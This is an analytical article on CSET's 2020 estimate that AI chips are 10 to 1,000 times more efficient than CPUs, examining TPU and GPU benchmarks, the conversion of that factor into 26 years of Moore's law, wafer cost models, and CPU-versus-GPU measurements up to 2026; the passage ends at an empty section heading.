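# The CSET estimate that AI chips are 10 to 1,000 times more efficient than CPUs

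## AI chips, CPUs and the benchmarks published up to 2019

In April 2020, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that chips specialised for AI run AI workloads tens to thousands of times faster and more efficiently than general-purpose processors. Their report, *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, came out while the US government was considering how to control the spread of AI technology.

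The baseline of the estimate is the central processing unit (CPU), the chip that runs the operating system and most programs in a laptop or server. A CPU has a modest number of powerful cores, each able to carry out almost any sequence of instructions. Khan and Mann compare it with several kinds of hardware that they call "AI chips". The most familiar is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which has thousands of simpler cores that do the same calculation on many numbers at once. Arizona State University's *The hardware revolution behind AI* recounts that GPUs were designed for video games and that AI researchers adopted them later.

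A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits an engineer can rewire after it leaves the factory. It consists largely of small lookup tables that the engineer fills in and chains together. In an example from the slides of Stanford CS149 (2025), a parallel computing course, eight such tables make a circuit that checks whether forty inputs are all on. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has circuits fixed for one kind of task, which for Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the arithmetic of neural networks. GPUs and ASICs dominate today. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples.

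A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training uses data to set the weights. Inference runs the trained network on new inputs, for instance to transcribe a spoken search. The two make different demands on a chip because a user is often waiting for the result of inference, but not for any single step of training.

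Comparisons of chips also use different measures. Speed is computations per second. Efficiency is computations per unit of energy, or speed divided by power, so a chip that is 20 times faster than a CPU and draws twice the power is 10 times more efficient. Cost-effectiveness is computations per dollar, counting the price of both the chip and the electricity. In *Why AI Chips Matter*, a short brief that accompanied the report, Khan (2020) gave the range of 10 to 1,000 for cost-effectiveness in training. Converting a ratio from one measure to another requires knowing the power draw and the price.

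### Why CPUs fell behind

From the 1960s until the 2010s, manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Over that period, according to CSET, chips became millions of times faster and more efficient. Every program benefited without needing new hardware designed for it.

A specialised chip was a poor investment in those conditions. Its designers had to recover a large fixed cost from a small number of buyers, while CPU makers spread theirs over the whole computer industry and kept improving their chips. If a specialised chip starts out ten times faster than the CPUs of its day and CPU speed doubles every two years, CPUs catch up after about 3.3 doublings, or just under seven years. If each doubling takes four years, the lead lasts about thirteen years.

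The doubling time did lengthen, and transistors in the leading chips of 2020 had features only a few atoms wide. CSET describes capital and talent costs growing faster than the industry could sustain. Google's engineers had described similar limits in their slides for the Hot Chips conference, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. They said that transistors were hardly improving, chips could not draw much more power, and manufacturers had already used up the gain from replacing one inefficient processor on a chip with several efficient ones. They thought the only path left was hardware that does a few tasks extremely well.

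AI chips needed buyers as well as a slowdown in CPU progress. Thompson and Spanuth (2018) name both causes, deep learning and the end of Moore's law, in the subtitle of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), which described the first TPU, Google discussed putting GPUs, FPGAs or custom ASICs into its data centres as early as 2006. It decided against them because the few applications that could have used special hardware ran almost for free on spare CPU capacity. In 2013 Google projected that if people searched by voice for three minutes a day, speech recognition with neural networks would double the computing its data centres had to do. Google therefore set out to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and had it working in data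 centres 15 months later.

In *Survey and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Accelerators* (August 2019), Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues described an explosion of new processors, which they too connected with the breakdown of Moore's law.

### Four design features in one matrix multiplication

CSET attributes the advantage of AI chips over CPUs to four design features: parallel calculation, low-precision numbers, faster memory access, and programming languages built for AI chips. All four apply to matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the computation in a neural network.

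A network layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has a square table of 65,536 weights. If a batch of 200 examples, each a row of 256 numbers, goes through the layer together, the layer produces 51,200 results. Each result is a sum of 256 products, so the batch needs about 13.1 million multiplications, each with an addition.

None of those results depends on another, so a chip can compute as many at once as it has circuits for. The first TPU has 65,536 units that multiply and add, one for each weight in the example. It takes in one row of the batch per clock cycle, and the whole batch in 200 cycles, or 0.3 microseconds. CSET contrasts this with sequential calculation in CPUs, which somewhat understates how much a CPU can do in parallel. Intel's Haswell, a server processor of the same period with 18 cores, has a peak of about 1,100 8-bit operations per cycle. The TPU's peak is 131,072, about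 116 times as many. Because the TPU's clock runs at less than a third of Haswell's speed, its peak per second is only about 35 times Haswell's, and the layer takes Haswell at least 10 microseconds.

The TPU has room for so many units partly because its control circuitry takes up only 2 percent of its area. Jouppi and colleagues note that the share is much larger in a CPU or a GPU. CPUs include a lot of hardware for speeding up programs whose next step is hard to predict, which the TPU can leave out because every step in a matrix multiplication is known in advance.

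Networks usually tolerate rounding, so for inference engineers can often convert the weights from floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers, which take only 256 different values. According to IBM Research's *How low-precision computing boosts efficiency*, many AI applications reach accurate enough results without precise arithmetic. Multiplying 8-bit integers can take 1/6 of the energy and 1/6 of the chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, and adding them can take 1/13 of the energy and 1/38 of the area. The TPU runs at a quarter of its full speed when both the weights and the inputs have 16 bits. Lower precision also saves memory. The weights in the example fill 64 kibibytes at 8 bits each and 256 kibibytes at 32 bits each.

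That matters because fetching the weights can take longer than using them. The first TPU keeps its weights in separate memory chips and reads them at 34 gigabytes per second, so the 65,536 weights take 1.9 microseconds to arrive, almost seven times as long as the multiplication takes with a batch of 200. At that batch size the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. They would be fully busy only with a batch of about 1,350, when loading and arithmetic take equally long.

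AI chips therefore keep data close to the arithmetic, which is the third feature. CSET's example is a chip that stores an entire AI algorithm, and the first TPU does this only in part. It holds intermediate results in 24 mebibytes of on-chip memory. The six networks that Google tested had between 5 and 100 million weights, and three of them would not fit in that space even at 8 bits per weight. Reading a large on-chip memory uses much more power than arithmetic does, so the matrix unit passes each input from one arithmetic unit to the next, multiplying it by a different weight each time. The chip thus reads each input from memory once and uses it 256 times. Memory capacity alone explains little here, since Haswell has 51 mebibytes on the chip and the TPU has 28.

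Finally, software has to translate the layer into instructions for the chip. The TPU has about a dozen instructions, and a single 12-byte instruction starts the multiplication of the whole batch. Programmers never write these instructions themselves. They describe the network in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, typically in 100 to 1,500 lines, and a compiler turns that code into TPU instructions. TensorFlow code also runs on CPUs and GPUs, so here the compiler is more specialised than the language.

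### Google's measurements of inference

The 2017 paper is the most detailed comparison from this period and the only one discussed here that measured a CPU's efficiency as well as its speed. Jouppi and colleagues ran six neural networks from Google's production services on servers with three different chips that were all in service at Google in 2015. The six networks represented 95 percent of the demand for neural-network inference in Google's data centres.

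| | Haswell CPU | K80 GPU (one of two dies) | First TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 22 nm | 28 nm | 28 nm |
| Peak, trillion operations per second | 2.6 (8-bit), 1.3 (floating point) | 2.8 (floating point) | 92 (8-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Power when busy | 145 W | 98 W | 40 W |

The TPU was on average about 15 to 30 times faster than the GPU or the CPU, and it completed 30 to 80 times more operations per watt. The gain came from the TPU's design rather than better transistors, since Intel made the Haswell CPU on a newer 22 nm process, which has denser transistors than the TPU's 28 nm process. Google was measuring its own product, but it tested the chips on the work it had bought the hardware to do.

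The GPU had twice the CPU's peak floating-point performance and three times its memory bandwidth, but it was only a little faster at inference because of limits on response time. Large batches keep a chip busy, but requests have to wait while the batch fills up and runs, and Google's services had strict limits on how long the slowest one percent of requests could take. So a GPU, which is an AI chip by CSET's definition, could run at close to the same speed as a CPU.

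I would be wrong to read that as a verdict on GPUs in general.

The K80 was slow for its generation as Google ran it. Google didn't use the boost mode and counted only one of the two dies on each card, which reduced the peak from the advertised 8.7 trillion operations per second to 2.8 trillion. Google also left out Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPU, which lacked the error protection that Google required in its servers.

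The kind of network mattered as much as the kind of chip. Four of the six networks were short of memory bandwidth on the TPU, for the reason the example gives. In a layer like that one, each weight is used in one multiplication per example in the batch. Keeping the arithmetic units busy took 1,350 examples at a time, but the most heavily batched of the four ran only 200, which capped it at about 15 percent of the chip's peak. The other two were convolutional networks, the sort used for images. They apply the same weights at many positions in a picture, so each weight is used in well over 1,350 multiplications and memory bandwidth does not limit them. They made up 5 percent of the workload. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that a TPU with the K80's faster memory would be 30 to 50 times faster than its rivals and 70 to 200 times better per watt, but Google had not built that chip.

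The efficiency figure also depends on which power is counted. TPUs sit on cards inside an ordinary Haswell server, and the range of 30 to 80 counts only the power the cards add. At rated power, a server with two Haswell processors draws 504 watts, or 252 per processor. Adding four TPUs raises the total to 861 watts, or 89 more per TPU. Combined with a speed advantage of 15 to 30 times, that makes the TPU 42 to 85 times as efficient as the CPU. If the host server's power is included, each TPU accounts for 215 watts, and the ratio drops to between 18 and 35. Using the power Google measured under load instead of the rated power, the ratio is 36 to 71 with the host included.

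### Measurements of training

The first TPU could only do inference. Its successor, the TPU v2, could also train networks. Two academic groups compared the TPU v2 with GPUs and CPUs in work that circulated in 2019.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Analysis of Deep Learning Hardware and Software Platforms*, the Harvard researchers Wang, Wei and Brooks distrusted benchmarks made up of a few popular networks, so they wrote a program that generates thousands of artificial ones, with anything from ten thousand to nearly a billion weights. They trained these networks on three cloud platforms. The CPU platform, with 16 Intel Skylake cores, had a peak of 2 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's V100 GPU had a peak of 125 trillion, about 60 times as much, and a TPU v2 board had a peak of 180 trillion, 90 times as much.

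Much of that gap depends on which figures are compared. The CPU figure is for 32-bit numbers, while the other two are for circuits that multiply 16-bit numbers. At 32 bits, the V100's peak is about 14 trillion operations per second, seven times the CPU's. The TPU board carries four chips, each with a peak some 22 times that of the CPU platform. None of these choices is improper, since AI chips are designed partly for low-precision arithmetic, but together they change the ratio of peak speeds by a factor of ten.

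In actual training, the largest fully connected networks, in which every input feeds every output as in the example layer, did best on the CPU. The CPU platform had 120 gigabytes of memory, while the V100 GPU has 16 and each TPU core has to hold a complete copy of the network in 8. Engineers can get round this limit by splitting a network over several chips, but the Harvard study did not test that. Of the two AI chips, the TPU did better with large batches and the GPU with small ones. Software updates made as much difference as many hardware upgrades. Within seven months, they sped up convolutional networks on the same TPUs by up to 2.5 times, fully connected ones by up to 7 times and recurrent ones, which process sequences step by step, by up to 9.7 times.

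In *Benchmarking the Performance and Energy Efficiency of AI Accelerators for AI Training*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) at Hong Kong Baptist University ran well-known image, speech and translation networks on an Intel CPU, three Nvidia GPUs, one AMD GPU and two generations of TPU. Moving from a V100 to a TPU sped up image networks by 1.5 to 2.7 times and the translation network Transformer by 1.1 to 1.7 times.

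They found that the networks used only 3 to 9 percent of the capacity of the V100's tensor cores in complete training runs. These circuits multiply small matrices in 16-bit precision and account for most of the chip's advertised speed. Turning them on at most doubled the speed of image networks and did little for language networks. A ratio calculated from peak speeds would assume that the GPU used all of this capacity. CPUs also fall short of their peak speeds, so the true ratio may not be smaller in proportion, but peak speeds are a poor guide to it. Stanford CS149 teaches a far more modest rule of thumb, that GPU cores give about 10 times the performance per watt of well-written CPU code, provided that the work divides into many parallel pieces and is limited by arithmetic rather than memory.

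The Hong Kong group measured the energy use of GPUs only. It found that the V100 used up to 5.2 times less energy than the other GPUs, which doesn't show how much more efficient it is than a CPU. The Harvard group did not report energy ratios against the CPU either. Of these three studies, only Google's has measurements that support such a ratio, and they are for inference on a chip from 2015.

None of the three covers FPGAs, which the Hong Kong researchers left for future work. FPGAs probably offer a smaller advantage than an ASIC built for the same task, because reconfigurable circuits use more area and energy than fixed ones.

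## The 2020 estimate and its conversion into 26 years of Moore's law

CSET drew its range from studies that others had published, which it surveyed in a section called "AI Chip Benchmarks" and an appendix, and ran no benchmarks of its own. The range therefore covers different AI chips, CPUs and networks, and both training and inference. It is not a margin of error around a best estimate. A comparison of one AI chip with one CPU on one task gives a single number, which can fall outside the range, as it did in Google's inference tests, where the GPU was only a little faster than the CPU.

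The report and the brief give the estimate in several forms.

| Source | Measure | Compared with | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, summary | Speed and efficiency, in training and inference | CPUs | "tens or even thousands of times" |
| CSET, introduction | Cost of delivering the same AI application | Older AI chips or general-purpose chips | Tens to thousands of times |
| CSET, summary | Overall costs and slowdowns | Older AI chips | At least ten times |
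| Khan | Cost-effectiveness in training | CPUs | 10 to 1,000 times |
| Khan | Cost-effectiveness over three years | Similar chips made with old technology | At least 10 times |
| Khan | Cost-effectiveness, both advantages together | Ordinary chips made with old technology | 100 to 10,000 times |

The upper bound in the summary is imprecise, since "thousands" could mean one thousand or several. The sentence in the introduction groups CPUs with outdated AI chips, so it is not a comparison with CPUs alone.

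### From efficiency to cost

According to CSET, AI chips are much more cost-effective than CPUs "as a result of their greater efficiency". How far that is true depends on how much of the cost is electricity. A computation costs a small share of the chip's price plus the electricity it uses:

cost per computation = price ÷ (speed × working life) + electricity price × energy per computation

A faster chip lowers the first term if its price does not rise as much as its speed, and a more efficient chip lowers the second. The overall cost ratio between two chips lies between the ratio of their first terms and the ratio of their second terms.

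Suppose a CPU costs $2,000 and draws 200 watts, while an AI chip costs $10,000, draws 400 watts and is 100 times faster. The AI chip is then 50 times as efficient and offers 20 times as much speed per dollar of purchase price. If both run continuously for three years and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the CPU costs $2,420 in total and the AI chip $10,841. The AI chip does 100 times the work, so it is about 22 times as cost-effective. This is close to 20 because the purchase price makes up most of the total cost. If electricity were ten times as expensive, the AI chip would be 34 times as cost-effective, and the figure would approach 50 only if the chips were almost free.

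A speed ratio that leaves out power and price tends to overstate the advantage of the newer, larger chip. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), better GPU performance has generally come with higher energy use and higher prices, unlike the CPU improvements of the late twentieth century.

The cost of using CPUs depends heavily on where in the range a project falls. Khan puts the cost of training the leading algorithms of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at $5 million to $100 million. Training the cheapest of these on CPUs would have cost $50 million at the bottom of the brief's range and $5 billion at the top. A large company could pay $50 million for an important project, but a cost of $5 billion would have ruled the project out.

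### How a factor of 1,000 becomes 26 years

CSET equates an AI chip that is a thousand times as efficient as a CPU with 26 years of CPU improvement driven by Moore's law. The conversion asks how many times CPUs would have to double their efficiency to reach that level, and how long each doubling takes:

years = doubling time × log₂(ratio)

A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so a gain of that size over 26 years means one doubling every 2.6 years. This is slower than the familiar form of Moore's law, which has one doubling every two years. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes about 20 years, and 26 years would bring a more than 8,000-fold gain.

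The 2.6-year figure matches a trend in the energy efficiency of computing. In 2011 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and colleagues calculated that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.6 years since the beginning of the computer age. Koomey reexamined the same data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that after 2000 the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern by which transistors needed less power as they shrank. Figures from the chip maker AMD for 2008 to 2016 almost exactly match the slower trend.

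Other estimates of the doubling time differ slightly. Koomey (2015), in *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”*, gave 2.7 years, and AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing* gives 2.5 years for the rate reached by 2015. At those rates, a 1,000-fold improvement would take 27 and 25 years, respectively. CSET's number probably comes from Koomey's later figure of 2.6 years, because only that figure gives 26 and CSET's sentence is about efficiency. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and a calculation that combined faster and slower periods could also give 26.

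| Doubling time | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 years (efficiency, long-run trend) | 5.3 years | 10.6 years | 15.9 years |
| 2 years (Moore's law) | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 19.9 years |
| 2.6 years (efficiency after 2000) | 8.6 years | 17.3 years | 25.9 years |
| 5 years (a hypothetical further slowdown) | 16.6 years | 33.2 years | 49.8 years |

The 26-year figure applies only to the top of the range, a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency. At the same rate of improvement, a 10-fold gain is equivalent to less than nine years. Google reported that its first TPU performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as competing chips, which is equivalent to between 13 and 16 years.

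Expressing the gap in years also makes it look more certain than it is, because a 100-fold range in efficiency becomes a threefold range in years. If a benchmark overstates an AI chip's advantage by a factor of two, the result changes by only 2.6 years. The assumed doubling time has a much larger effect because the result is proportional to it, even though it has nothing to do with AI chips.

Koomey's trend is a reasonable choice for this purpose. It describes efficiency at peak output, which Koomey considers the wrong measure for most computers because they spend nearly all their time idle or on light work. Peak efficiency is a better measure for chips that train neural networks, since they are kept busy. But the trend covers general computing, and a CPU can improve faster than the trend on neural networks if its designers borrow features from AI chips, such as circuits for low-precision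 arithmetic.

CPUs took about 24 years, slightly less than 26, to make their last thousandfold efficiency gain before the 2020 report. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, and at 2.6 years per doubling, 7.7 of them fit between 2000 and 2020. The other 2.3, at the earlier rate of 1.6 years, go back to 1996. This assumes that the slower rate held until 2020, which is roughly what Koomey expected in 2015 based on AMD's plans.

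A gain from design differs from 26 years of steady progress because it is hard to repeat. Once engineers have gone from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, they have only a few bits left to remove. They also have little control circuitry left to strip out, since the first TPU already had very little. Further gains then depend on better transistors and new design ideas, as they do for any other chip. The comparison also holds only for AI workloads, whereas Moore's law benefited every program. CSET defines AI chips as those that gain speed and efficiency on AI calculations at the expense of other calculations.

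The 26 years are how long CPUs would take, at a constant rate of progress, to match an AI chip from 2020. They are not a forecast of when CPUs will catch up, because AI chips would also have improved by then. If both kinds of chip improved at the same rate, the efficiency ratio between them would stay at 1,000.

### The penalty for old technology

The brief adds a second advantage, which comes from manufacturing. Chip makers name each generation of their technology, or process node, by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors. Khan counts a chip as state-of-the-art if its node is 16 nm or smaller. In 2020 that covered the four most advanced generations, which were up to five years old. He estimates that, over a typical working life of three years, such chips are at least 10 times more cost-effective than similar chips made with old technology.

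An older chip can be cheap to buy but expensive overall because of the electricity it uses. Older transistors are larger, slower and use more power, and the power bill keeps growing for as long as the chip runs.

Khan does not say how old "old technology" is, and the age matters a lot. According to *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, a TechSpot article, a 5 nm chip uses 30 percent less power than a 7 nm chip at the same performance, which makes it about 1.4 times as efficient. If every generation brought the same gain, a tenfold difference in efficiency would take six or seven generations. Some earlier generations probably brought larger gains, but a chip that just misses the 16 nm cutoff can't be ten times less efficient than one that just meets it, so the factor of 10 must refer to much older chips.

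In *Compute is not a commodity*, Buteau reports a higher figure from a 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu, which cites an estimate that AI chips on leading nodes are about 33 times more cost-effective than those on trailing nodes. This is consistent with "at least 10". Buteau warns against treating 33 as a constant, because it depends on the reference chip, how busy that chip is, the electricity price and the data centre's overhead.

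### What a chip costs in CSET's model

To quantify the manufacturing advantage, CSET built a cost model of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and others. The model estimates what TSMC would charge in 2020 for a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once, and then for a single chip. The hypothetical chip has the same area as Nvidia's P100, a GPU from 2016. 3DTested's *TSMC’s Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* gives that area as 610 square millimetres and the transistor count at 5 nm as 90.7 billion. The model also includes energy use and the costs of assembly, testing and packaging.

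| Node | Investment per wafer of yearly capacity | Capital used up per wafer in 2020 | Wafer price | Chip price | Chips per wafer (wafer price divided by chip price) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $11,220 | $993 | $3,984 | $331 | 12 |
| 10 nm | $13,169 | $1,494 | $5,992 | $274 | 22 |
| 7 nm | $14,267 | $2,330 | $9,346 | $233 | 40 |
| 5 nm | $16,746 | $4,235 | $16,988 | $238 | 71 |

The investment column gives TSMC's factory spending per wafer of annual capacity, which CSET estimated by fitting an exponential curve to the cost and capacity of 23 TSMC fabrication sites. CSET assumed that a production line loses 25.29 percent of its remaining value each year. The 5 nm line was new in 2020, so depreciation per wafer was 25.29 percent of the $16,746 investment, or $4,235. Depreciation made up 24.93 percent of TSMC's revenue from 2004 to 2018, and CSET assumed the same share for every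 node. Dividing $4,235 by 24.93 percent gives a price of $16,988 per wafer. The estimated price of a 7 nm wafer is much lower, mainly because in CSET's model that line had already lost about 35 percent of its value by 2020.

The last column, which follows from the two before it, makes sense if every chip in the model has the same number of transistors. On 16/12 nm, 90.7 billion transistors need about six times as much silicon as on 5 nm, so the $331 pays for the equivalent of several ordinary chips. TechSpot instead describes the chips as about 600 square millimetres on each node, but then a 7 nm wafer would hold as many chips as a 5 nm wafer, and each 7 nm chip would cost about $131 instead of $233. A fixed transistor count is the better unit for comparing costs, because older nodes need roughly that much more silicon to hold the same circuits.

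Scotten Jones, whose company sells cost models to the chip industry, objects to CSET's calculation in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020) because costs and profit margins do not make up the same share of the price on every node. New nodes have higher depreciation and lower margins than old ones, which are fully depreciated. He also says the depreciation rate makes no sense, since TSMC writes off equipment in equal parts over five years and buildings over ten. His own model, which he checked against TSMC's reported spending and depreciation, gives a higher price than CSET's for 90 nm wafers and a lower one for 5 nm wafers, though he says CSET's prices are not off by an order of magnitude.

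Jones has a product to sell, but his criticism does not weaken CSET's conclusion. If old chips cost more than the model assumes and new ones cost less, new chips have a larger advantage than CSET calculated.

A bigger problem is whose costs the model counts. The price per chip hardly changes across the four generations in the table, so any large difference in total cost would have to come mostly from electricity. A chip that draws 300 watts for three years uses about $630 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the $238 that TSMC would charge for a 5 nm chip. At these prices, efficiency determines which generation costs less overall. Buteau also describes energy costs as exceeding production costs, especially on older nodes.

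However, $238 is what a chip designer pays TSMC. A laboratory that buys a finished GPU also pays for memory, design work and the designer's profit. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* notes that Nvidia's margins are relatively high, which makes its GPUs worse value than some custom ASICs. For a GPU that sells for $10,000, the same $630 of electricity is a minor expense. An old chip's disadvantage then depends mostly on its price and speed, and less on its higher power bill.

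Even so, old GPUs can be poor value on purchase price alone. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, adjusted for inflation, but delivers about 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. The P100 is a 16 nm chip, so it would have counted as state-of-the-art under Khan's definition. But the ratio reflects about nine years of new chip designs as well as smaller transistors, and it doesn't separate their contributions.

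### Whether the two factors multiply

Khan multiplies the manufacturing factor of 10 by the design range of 10 to 1,000 and gets 100 to 10,000. Strictly, both ends of that range are minimums, because the manufacturing factor is "at least 10". With Buteau's manufacturing factor of 33, the range would be 330 to 33,000.

The product compares a new AI chip with an old CPU. It is correct if an older node makes CPUs and AI chips worse by the same factor, and if the benchmarks compare chips on similar nodes. CSET describes its cost comparison as one between state-of-the-art AI chips and state-of-the-art CPUs. If the AI chip in a benchmark has the newer node, the benchmark counts part of the manufacturing gain as a design gain, and multiplying by 10 counts it again. Google's test of the first TPU avoids this error because the CPU had the newer node. In a survey of many studies, each one needs the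 same check.

Even with matched nodes, multiplying the factors is only approximate, because cost is the sum of hardware and electricity. Say a task costs $1 in hardware and $1 in electricity on a new AI chip. On an old-node AI chip, the hardware cost is the same but the electricity cost is 19 times as high, so the task costs $20, ten times as much. On a new CPU, the task costs $20 in hardware and $100 in electricity, 60 times as much as on the new AI chip. Multiplying 10 by 60 gives an estimate that the task costs 600 times as much on an old CPU. But the old CPU's electricity costs 19 times $100, which brings the total to $1,920, or 960 times the cost on the new AI chip. The product is too low in this example, but double-counted manufacturing gains would make it too high. Without the nodes and prices behind each benchmark, it is hard to tell which error is larger.

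The combined range also describes a choice that few people would make. Someone who can get new CPUs but no AI chips loses a factor of 10 to 1,000 in efficiency, which is the range for chip design alone. If the limit is old manufacturing technology, they can still build or buy AI chips made with it, so they lose a factor of 10, or perhaps 33. A laboratory would lose a factor of 10,000 only if it trained on outdated CPUs and the task was one on which AI chips have their greatest advantage.

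## How the gap looks in measurements from 2021 to 2026

In an online discussion of a GPU performance forecast, a reader asked how CSET's "thousands of times" could be right when the forecast's graph showed a smaller gain for GPUs since 2006. One of the forecasters replied that a factor of 1,000 was very plausible from CPU to GPU but implausible from GPU to TPU, and that the answer depended on the exact comparison.

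Three ratios are easy to confuse. CSET compared AI chips with CPUs, while a comparison of a TPU with a GPU is between two AI chips. The graph compared new GPUs with old ones. It could neither confirm nor refute CSET's range, because GPUs may already have been far ahead of CPUs in 2006.

### Peak figures for a current GPU and CPU

Intel's server CPUs have had a matrix unit, called AMX, since the Sapphire Rapids generation. It multiplies small blocks of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, much like the tensor cores in an Nvidia GPU. Without it, the CPU relies on its vector unit, AVX-512, which works on one row of numbers at a time. According to *CoX-MoE* (2026), a paper on sharing language models between CPUs and GPUs, a Sapphire Rapids CPU peaks at about 18 trillion 16-bit operations per second with AVX-512 and 144 trillion with AMX.

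Nvidia's B200 is a suitable GPU to compare with Intel's Sapphire Rapids CPUs. Nvidia (2026) lists 36,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second in the datasheet for a server with eight B200s, or 4,500 trillion per GPU. The datasheet also gives twice that speed for networks with enough zeros among their weights for the chip to skip half the work. A chip runs about half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so the B200's 16-bit peak is about 2,250 trillion operations per second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives its power as 1,200 watts, while the top Sapphire Rapids CPUs are rated at about 350 watts.

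| | B200 GPU | CPU with vector unit only | CPU with matrix unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, trillion 16-bit operations per second | 2,250 | 18 | 144 |
| Rated power | 1,200 W | 350 W | 350 W |
| GPU's advantage in speed | – | 125 times | 16 times |
| GPU's advantage in efficiency | – | 36 times | 4.6 times |

The matrix unit cuts the GPU's lead by a factor of eight. Both ratios are well inside CSET's range of 10 to 1,000 without it, but using it brings the speed ratio down to near the bottom of the range and the efficiency ratio below 10.

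A newer CPU does better still. *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* (2025) gives 784 trillion 8-bit operations per second for Granite Rapids, two generations after Sapphire Rapids. The B200 is only 5.7 times as fast, and 2.4 times as efficient if the CPU draws 500 watts, the rating Lenovo (2026) lists for each of two large Granite Rapids chips. If the 784 trillion refers to a server with two CPUs, both ratios double.

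The choice of number format can change the result even more. Nvidia's datasheet works out at 9 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for each B200. The vector unit in Sapphire Rapids does about 9 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so on those figures the GPU is 1,000 times faster. At the other extreme, Nvidia gave up most of the 8-bit integer speed in the B200's successor, the B300, in favour of 4-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware puts the B300 at about 300 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, less than half the figure for Granite Rapids. Both comparisons use real specifications, but neither is sensible, since anyone with a B300 would use a different format and few people would run a large network in 32 bits on a CPU.

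Chips also rarely reach their peak performance, mainly because data arrives too slowly. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, add that efficiency figures change with batch size, input length and precision, and that comparisons should include the power used by the whole platform. Including it makes a large difference for the B200, because Nvidia's eight-GPU server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, or about 1,790 watts per GPU, which is about 50% more than the GPU's own rating.

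CPUs can fall further short of their peak speeds than GPUs do, so a datasheet comparison can understate a GPU's lead as well as exaggerate it. *LIA* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured 20 trillion operations per second in matrix multiplication on Sapphire Rapids, a seventh of the peak, and 40 trillion on Granite Rapids. *DualPace* (Lin, Wu and Chow, 2026) cites *LIA* for a comparison with Nvidia's H100 GPU, in which Sapphire Rapids ran at 4 to 11 percent of the H100's speed on multiplications limited by arithmetic. The GPU was therefore 9 to 25 times faster, although its peak is only about seven times the CPU's.

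### Language models on CPUs and GPUs

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, and then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To generate each token, the chip has to read the model's weights and the stored results for the earlier text, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. CPUs trail GPUs by less at this stage. On multiplications limited by memory, Sapphire Rapids ran at 15 to 35 percent of the H100's speed, so the GPU was three to seven times as fast.

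Lin and colleagues timed individual operations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, on a 12-core Sapphire Rapids CPU and an RTX 4090, a GPU sold mainly for gaming. In the model's large matrix multiplications, the GPU was up to nearly 100 times faster than the CPU using its vector unit and roughly 10 times faster than the CPU using its matrix unit. In attention, which relates each token to the earlier text, the two chips were about equal for a single request, and the GPU was up to about ten times faster for larger batches.

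The matrix unit helps little when the CPU handles few requests at once. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports gains of 1 to 4 percent at small batch sizes and hundreds of percent at large ones.

For a whole model, the best source is MLPerf, an industry benchmark to which companies submit their own results. Lenovo (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on a server with two Intel Xeon 6787P (Granite Rapids) CPUs and no GPU. The server generated 776 tokens per second in the offline test, in which all requests are available from the start. Nvidia had set the GPU record for this model in an earlier round, and its *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists the result as 18,370 tokens per second per GPU. One GPU was thus 24 times as fast as the two CPUs together, or 47 times as fast as one CPU.

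The two CPUs have a combined power rating of 700 watts. If the GPU drew between 1,000 and 1,400 watts, it generated very roughly 12 to 17 times as many tokens per unit of energy. This estimate leaves out the GPU's host server and the CPUs' memory, but it is still the closest there is to a current test of CSET's efficiency claim, and it falls near the bottom of the range. It covers only inference, whereas Khan's version of the range was for training. It also covers only Intel's CPUs, because no other maker of server processors submits CPU-only results.

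Using a different CPU test would halve the ratio. When Lenovo measured power efficiency in July 2026, a 96-core CPU generated 8 million tokens per kilowatt-hour with the same model while serving 128 users. The MLPerf result comes to about 4 million at rated power. The two tests used different CPUs and different requests, so only the MLPerf figure should be compared with Nvidia's. In Lenovo's test, the CPU generated more tokens per kilowatt-hour as the number of users rose, for all three models tested.

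### Specialised accelerators against GPUs

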